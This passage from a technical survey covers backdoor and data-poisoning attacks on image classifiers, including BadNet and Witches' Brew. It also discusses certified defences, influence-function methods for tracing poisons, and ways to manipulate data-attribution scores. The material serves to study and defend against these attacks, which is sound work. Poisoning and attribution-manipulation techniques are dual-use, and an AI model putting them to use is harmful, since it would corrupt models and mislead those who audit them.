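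In a 2020 NeurIPS meta-review of the paper, the reviewer accepted that the effect was interesting but questioned whether "trade-off" was the right word for it. The reviewer thought the experiments showed that robust networks use different features, and so pick up triggers that always appear with the correct label. On this reading, whether robustness to small changes makes a network more vulnerable to backdoors depends on whether the trigger is the kind of feature that adversarial training favours.

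Later experiments support that reading. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the trigger and the attack used in training. With a checkerboard patch on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate rose with the maximum-norm budget up to 12/255, as Weng and colleagues had found. At 16/255 it fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

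Adversarial training worked better with a spatial attack, which distorts a patch by moving pixels slightly instead of changing their values. This training lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 3.03%, with a clean accuracy of 84.21%. Random movements that reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount left the success rate at 44.98%, so the worst-case search was important. Spatial training did not work well against a faint picture blended over the whole image, but maximum-norm training at just 4/255 reduced that backdoor's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%.

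Developers usually don't know the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined the two attacks. This lowered the average success rate across seven backdoors from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. A method that repairs the network after training kept accuracy at 88.20% and reduced the success rate to 7.77%, but it needs some data known to be clean.

Weng and colleagues also found that a standard repair method, which reconstructs the likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it, removed backdoors more completely from adversarially trained networks. After the repair, a complex watermark trigger on CIFAR-10 still worked 1.2% of the time in an adversarially trained network, compared with 39.3% in an ordinary one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary network had learned its backdoor from mislabelled images and the adversarially trained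 network from correctly labelled ones.

Some patterns act like backdoors even though nobody has tampered with the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for them in five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. One search still found patterns that worked more than 70% of the time in networks trained with small Euclidean budgets. At a budget of 5.0, the patterns it found were too large to count as valid. Adversarial training gave some protection but noticeably reduced accuracy, and a larger budget did not always protect more.

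*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still gives the general finding of this research as that defending against certain adversarial attacks may make models more vulnerable to backdoors. Both qualifications are needed, because Gao and colleagues reversed the result by changing the attack used in training. Nearly all of these experiments used small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of model.

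### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can guarantee resistance to either kind of change, but only to the kind it was set up for. In the usual version, the developer adds random noise to a test input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the winning label of two gets a share p of the votes, the vote cannot change for any Euclidean perturbation smaller than

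σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. At p = 0.99 it is 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the losing label's region. Changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the vote changes soonest if the losing label occupies everything beyond a flat boundary and the input moves straight towards that boundary. When 90% of the cloud is on the near side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, and the vote is tied once the centre reaches it. The developer estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

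Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the argument works for any function with two possible outputs. Training a classifier and then using it on a test input is such a function, with the training labels among its inputs. They therefore add the noise to the labels. Each label flips with probability q, a classifier learns from the result, and the prediction is the majority vote over all possible sets of flips. An attacker who changes r labels can't change the vote if

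r ≤ log(1 / (4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q))

With q = 0.1, a vote certifies only three flips even when the losing label gets a millionth of the vote. Certifying 23 flips with q = 0.0001 would require a losing share of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵, which is too small to establish by training classifiers and counting votes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the counting by fitting only a least-squares classifier on fixed features. Its output for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels:

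prediction = α₁y₁ + … + αₙyₙ

Each αᵢ is the exact influence of one label on this prediction. For example, the prediction at x = 4 in the three-point regression is (4y₁ + 8y₂ + 12y₃)/14. The random flips are independent, so a standard inequality bounds the probability that they push this sum across the threshold between the two labels. The calculation needs no sampling, and the guarantee is certain.

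They tested the method on 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish. In an undefended classifier, flipping at most 23 labels could change the prediction for more than 99% of test images, with the attacker free to choose different flips for each image. The smoothed classifier was correct on 81.3% of test images and guaranteed to stay correct on them under any 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, using features learned without labels, a smoothed classifier had the same kind of guarantee on half of the test images for up to 175 flips among 50,000 labels. Smoothing somewhat lowered accuracy on clean data. For telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, one smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for the undefended one.

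A certificate for input changes gives no protection against poisoning. If an attacker has poisoned the training data so that a network labels a particular image of an otter as a Labrador, smoothing the input can certify that the wrong label will persist under small perturbations. Similarly, a certificate for label flips doesn't rule out adversarial examples, because it applies only to a fixed test input.

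Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their guarantee also covers images edited until their features no longer match their labels, because this is equivalent to changing the label. That claim seems too strong. Flipping a label leaves the α weights unchanged, but editing a training image changes its features and therefore the weights, so their proof doesn't cover Koh and Liang's attack. The general method could cover it if the developer added noise to the training images instead of the labels. But because the prediction is not a weighted sum of the pixels, the developer couldn't use the least-squares shortcut and would have to retrain for every draw of the noise.

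## Tracing robustness and attacks back to training examples

When a network fails on an attacked image, its developer may want to know which training examples are responsible. Someone who suspects data poisoning wants to know the same about a wrong prediction on an unaltered image. Influence functions can help with both, but the calculation changes when the loss is measured under attack.

### Influence on the loss under attack

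For a network with ordinary training, only the test gradient changes. One finds the worst perturbation of the test image, computes the parameter gradient at the altered image, and puts it into the usual formula:

change in robust test loss on removing z ≈ (1/n) · g(attacked test image) · H⁻¹ g(z)

H and g(z) still come from the clean training images. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbation fixed if a single perturbation is worse than all the others.

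Once a network has actually been retrained without some of its training examples, the attacker can search for a new perturbation of the same photograph. The worst loss over all allowed perturbations is at least as high as the loss on the old adversarial image, so removing a few examples might repair that image but leave the network just as vulnerable to another perturbation. Anyone who checks such estimates by retraining therefore has to rerun the attack.

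For an adversarially trained network, g(z) and H change too. The gradient g(z) now comes from the attacked version of the training example, and H has to describe the curvature of the average worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem covers only first derivatives, so one can't compute this curvature by treating the attacked images as fixed data. When the parameters move, the worst perturbation moves too, and this changes the gradient further. If the worst perturbation lies inside the budget and moves smoothly, the curvature of one example's worst-case loss is

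(curvature in θ with the perturbation held fixed) + M K⁻¹ Mᵀ

Here M is the mixed derivative at the attacked image, Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, and K measures how sharply the loss falls around the worst perturbation. The extra term can only add curvature, so leaving it out makes the loss look too flat, and the formula tends to overestimate how far the parameters move. A pixel that has reached the limit of its budget adds nothing to this term, because it stays at the limit when the parameters change slightly, though a larger change can move it to the opposite limit.

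### When the worst perturbation jumps

The three-point regression shows what such a jump does to the estimate. Take the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2) again, and let an attacker move each input by up to 0.1. The attacker gains most by moving the inputs to 0.9, 1.9 and 3.1, which increases every gap between the line and a label. Adversarial training then gives the same slope as least squares on the moved points:

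θ = 10.9 / 14.03 ≈ 0.777

The influence formula predicts that removing the third point will raise the slope by 0.090. The slope actually rises by 0.223, to exactly 1. This error is about as large as the error in ordinary training.

The formula fails at the new slope of 1. The line now passes through both remaining points, so the attacker does equal damage by moving an input left or right. Moving left does more damage if the slope is slightly below 1, and moving right does more if it is slightly above. The worst-case loss therefore has a corner at 1, which keeps the slope there when the second point gets a little extra weight. The formula instead predicts that the slope will rise by 0.043 per unit of weight if the attack happened to move the inputs left, and fall by 0.037 if it moved them right. Putting the third point back doesn't change the slope either, until its weight reaches about 0.08.

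A deep network is trained on thousands of images, and each jump affects only one image's share of the loss. Many small corners might together act like extra curvature, making the total loss smoother than in this example. The formula would still leave out that curvature if it held every perturbation fixed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also starts from a random point, so two runs can give different perturbations, and therefore different influence scores, for the same network.

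### Influence scores under data augmentation

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) applied the formula to attacked test images, using ResNet-50 networks without adversarial training. Each network was trained on CIFAR-10 with one of three kinds of data augmentation: ordinary changes such as cropping and rotation, images from a generative network, or Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The researchers computed the influence of 50,000 original and 50,000 augmented training images on 200 test images and their PGD-altered copies.

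The augmented images influenced the networks much more than the originals did. Mixup lowered the clean error but gave the highest error under attack. Generated images gave the lowest error under attack. Ordinary augmentation gave the lowest clean error and was also among the most robust.

The influence result is weak evidence about the effect of training without the augmented images. The study measured clean error, error under attack, sensitivity to random changes and influence, but it did not remove the high-scoring images and retrain. Basu and colleagues had found that influence estimates agreed poorly with retraining for this network and dataset. Augmented images may also score highly just because they are harder to fit and so have larger gradients.

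### Hard examples in adversarial training

In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) ranked training images by how hard they are to learn under attack, a method that doesn't require a Hessian. Their measure, learning stability, is the share of training epochs in which the network correctly classifies the attacked version of an image. They call images with low stability low-quality. Many of these look ambiguous or fit their labels poorly, but after inspecting them, the researchers concluded that wrong labels alone don't explain the pattern. The ranking stayed similar across random starts, network designs and adversarial training methods.

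They then removed images in order of quality, worst first, and repeated adversarial training from scratch. They limited perturbations to 8/255 in maximum norm and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. With PGD training, they could remove up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet and lose less than 1% in robust accuracy. Removing the same number of images at random lowered robust accuracy quickly. On CIFAR-10, removing only the worst images gave slightly higher robust accuracy than training on the full dataset.

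Removing low-quality images also eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, once about 30% of the images were gone for PGD training or 50% for TRADES. Removing images at random usually didn't eliminate it. Removing the low-quality images also narrowed the gap between robust accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack, so these images seem to make networks look more robust under PGD than they are.

Retraining confirmed that the ranking picks out large groups of images that adversarial training doesn't need, but it did not measure the effect of any single image. These images can still be useful for ordinary training. When Dong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into a high-quality and a low-quality half, ordinary training on the low-quality half gave higher clean accuracy than training on the high-quality half.

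In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain why an attack makes hard examples matter more in training. They compare a hard example, near the decision boundary of a logistic classifier, with an easy one far from it. If their scores in favour of the correct label are 1 and 5, and an attack lowers both by 0.5, the probability of the wrong label rises from 0.27 to 0.38 for the hard example, but only from 0.007 to 0.011 for the easy one. An example's gradient is proportional to this probability, so the attack adds far more to the hard example's influence on the parameters.

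Lee and colleagues measured the difficulty of each CIFAR-10 training image by how often the network misclassified it during training. At the first cut in the learning rate, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images didn't change. The memorisation behind robust overfitting therefore seems to be concentrated in the hard images.

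In one experiment, networks trained on all the images for 100 epochs, then continued either with all of them or without the hard ones. Dropping the hard images raised the robust test accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than it raised the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained ones. This shows that training on hard images does harm late in training, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the networks had never seen them.

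Deciding in advance how many images to remove is difficult, so Lee and colleagues propose keeping them all and softening their labels. Their method trains the network to be less certain about harder images, such as a blurry picture of a dog. They report that this improves robustness and still lets the network learn something from hard images.

Both measures of difficulty describe how well a network learns an image, whereas influence scores estimate how training on that image changes predictions on other images. Difficulty and influence are related through the size of the image's gradient, but training on an image with a large gradient can improve or worsen the prediction on a given test image, depending on the gradient's direction.

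### Recognising adversarial inputs

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, used influence to decide whether an input is adversarial. For a normal image, the training images that most support the network's prediction tend to be close to it in the network's internal representation. For an adversarial image they are often far away. The method goes like this:

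1. Compute the influence of every training image on the prediction for the new input, and pick the most helpful and most harmful ones.
2. Measure how far these images are from the input in the internal representation, and where they rank among its nearest neighbours.
3. Give the distances and ranks to a logistic regression that has learned to separate normal from adversarial inputs.

Cohen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with six attacks, including PGD and the fast gradient sign method. Each dataset had 49,000 training images, 1,000 validation images for fitting the detector and 10,000 test images, excluding any that the network misclassified before an attack. They report that the detector identified attacks better than three earlier methods did. However, these six attacks aim only to fool the classifier, and attackers who also try to evade the detector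 are harder to stop.

The method is also slow, because it computes 49,000 influence scores for every new input. A service that answers thousands of requests a second couldn't use it in this form.

### Finding the target of a poisoning attack

If an attacker has changed one prediction with a few poisoned training examples, those examples should have unusually high influence on it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that the usual influence estimates often miss them. By the end of training, the network has fitted the poisoned examples with high confidence, so their losses and gradients are close to zero. The estimates of their influence are then also close to zero, even if the prediction depends entirely on them.

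Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". A network trained without the zeros was nearly as likely to call a new zero a frog as an airplane. Adding them to the training set made the network always choose "airplane", so they were clearly responsible. Renormalising the estimates fixes the problem by preventing a small gradient from lowering an example's estimated influence.

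The table shows how well each method ranked the 150 digits, averaged over 30 trials. A score of 1 means all 150 came first, and a random ranking would score about 0.015. Representer points are an influence method that uses only the network's last layer.

| Method | Original | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| Representer points | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| TracIn, counting examples only when training uses them | 0.140 | 0.617 |
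| TracIn, all examples at every checkpoint | 0.309 | 0.977 |

The best method compares the directions of gradients throughout training. Influence functions improved too but remained poor, and their scores varied greatly between trials.

A defender usually doesn't know which prediction the attacker wanted to change. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore look for test inputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples, since an ordinary prediction tends to depend weakly on many. They then remove the training examples that most influenced the likely target. In the best cases, the renormalised influence scores identified 100% of the malicious examples without flagging any clean ones. They tested the method on images, text and speech, and against an attacker who designed the poisons to evade it.

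### Finding poisons from one wrong prediction

*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single test image known to be affected by the attack. It scores every training image by its influence on the wrong prediction. It then gives the test image a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and computes the scores again. Nearly every such change lowers the scores of poisoned training images, but the scores of clean images show no consistent pattern. The method flags training images whose scores fall far enough almost every time.

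They compared this with thresholds on plain EK-FAC scores, using ResNet-18. One attack hides a faint pattern across the whole image and BadNet adds a small patch in the corner, and both change the label. Witches' Brew makes faint edits but keeps the label. Poisoned images made up 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.25% of CIFAR-100, except that BadNet needed 0.7% of CIFAR-100. The table shows the share of poisoned images each method found and its precision, which is the share of flagged images that were poisoned.

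| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC: found | EK-FAC: precision | Delta-Influence: found | Delta-Influence: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hidden pattern | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, hidden pattern | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
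| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

Retraining without the images flagged by Delta-Influence reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six cases, while removing those flagged by EK-FAC did so in three. The 2026 journal version of *Delta-Influence* likewise concludes that EK-FAC often fails to trace abnormal behaviour to the poisoned data.

Removing everything a low-precision method flags throws away a lot of good data. To catch the 500 images with a hidden pattern in CIFAR-10, EK-FAC flagged roughly 17,000 images, a third of the training set, while Delta-Influence flagged about 3,800. Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC's precision was slightly below the 1% that random selection would have achieved.

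Delta-Influence found only a fifth of the Witches' Brew poisons in CIFAR-10, but removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. To find out why, Li and colleagues removed the other four-fifths of the poisons instead, and the attack still worked every time. They conclude that a few of the poisons cause nearly all of the attack's effect. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the reported precision implies that the flagged set also contained more than 2,800 clean images, and removing those may have helped. A better control would remove only the hundred or so poisons that the method found.

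EK-FAC did better on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, where the poisons made up 10% of the data. It stopped all three attacks but reduced accuracy more than Delta-Influence did. For BadNet, accuracy after retraining was 68.7% with EK-FAC and 79.7% with Delta-Influence. When the methods started from ten affected test images instead of one, the accuracies were 75.8% and 79.9%. So EK-FAC's scores can contain information about poisons, even though the method failed on the CIFAR datasets.

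### Manipulating influence scores

Attackers can also target influence scores. If a company pays people according to how much their data influenced a model, those people have a reason to inflate their scores.

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, showed that the person who trains a model can alter influence scores as desired by making small changes to the model, without touching the data. The 2024 version, *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, reports tests on logistic regression with fixed ResNet-50 features. The researchers picked 50 training images at random and tried to move each to first place in the ranking. With accuracy losses limited to three percentage points, they succeeded for 64% of the images from CIFAR-10, 88% from a dataset of pets and 74% from Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects.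 Allowing slightly larger losses raised the rates to between 85% and 94%. But they also proved that some examples have scores that no choice of model can manipulate.

Multiplying all of a model's weights by a constant is sometimes enough to manipulate the influence scores, because it changes the predicted probabilities while leaving the predicted labels the same. When others used such scores to make a model fairer, the manipulation changed a measure of fairness by up to 16%.

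Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor who can submit test examples can detect made-up scores. Scores computed honestly from a manipulated model pass this check, so to catch these an auditor would need access to the training process or its records.

A data contributor can also inflate their pay by altering only their own data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a developer pays for the 100 training examples that most influence each validation prediction. The attacker contributes 100 slightly altered images to a training set of 11,000. One version of the attack, which uses knowledge of the data distribution, raised the attacker's share of payments to between 206% and 456% of its original level.

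The other version needs only the predictions of the developer's previous model. The attacker makes adversarial examples against that model and contributes them, correctly labeled, as training data. The old model fits these examples badly, so they have large gradients and tend to have high influence on the next model too. For logistic regression on MNIST, the attacker's share rose from 0.98% to 6.31%. The attack raised the share to 185–644% of its original level across the image tests, and to 263% in a small text model. Random changes of the same size had little effect on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%.

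Ignoring the size of gradients, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, might remove the reward for contributing adversarial examples. An attacker could still try to control the gradients' direction, as Witches' Brew does. Wang and colleagues call for more robust attribution methods but don't propose one.

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculate how far each attribution score could move under a given budget of change to the training data. If the possible ranges of two scores don't overlap, no change within the budget can reverse their order. They worked with TRAK, a method that treats the network as linear around its trained parameters. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee the order of 68.7% of the pairs of scores they compared, but none when they used ordinary Euclidean distance in the same analysis.

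The improvement comes from a different distance measure, which counts a change as larger if it lies in a direction in which the training data vary little. The budget therefore allows less movement in those directions, which are the ones that Koh and Liang's edits exploited. The two percentages describe different sets of allowed changes, and an attacker's edits may be small in pixel terms but fall outside the certified set. The network was a pretrained ResNet-18 in which only the last layer, with 5,130 parameters, was trained on CIFAR-10. The guarantee also assumes that the network's parameters are fixed, so it doesn't cover the manipulated models of Yadav and colleagues.
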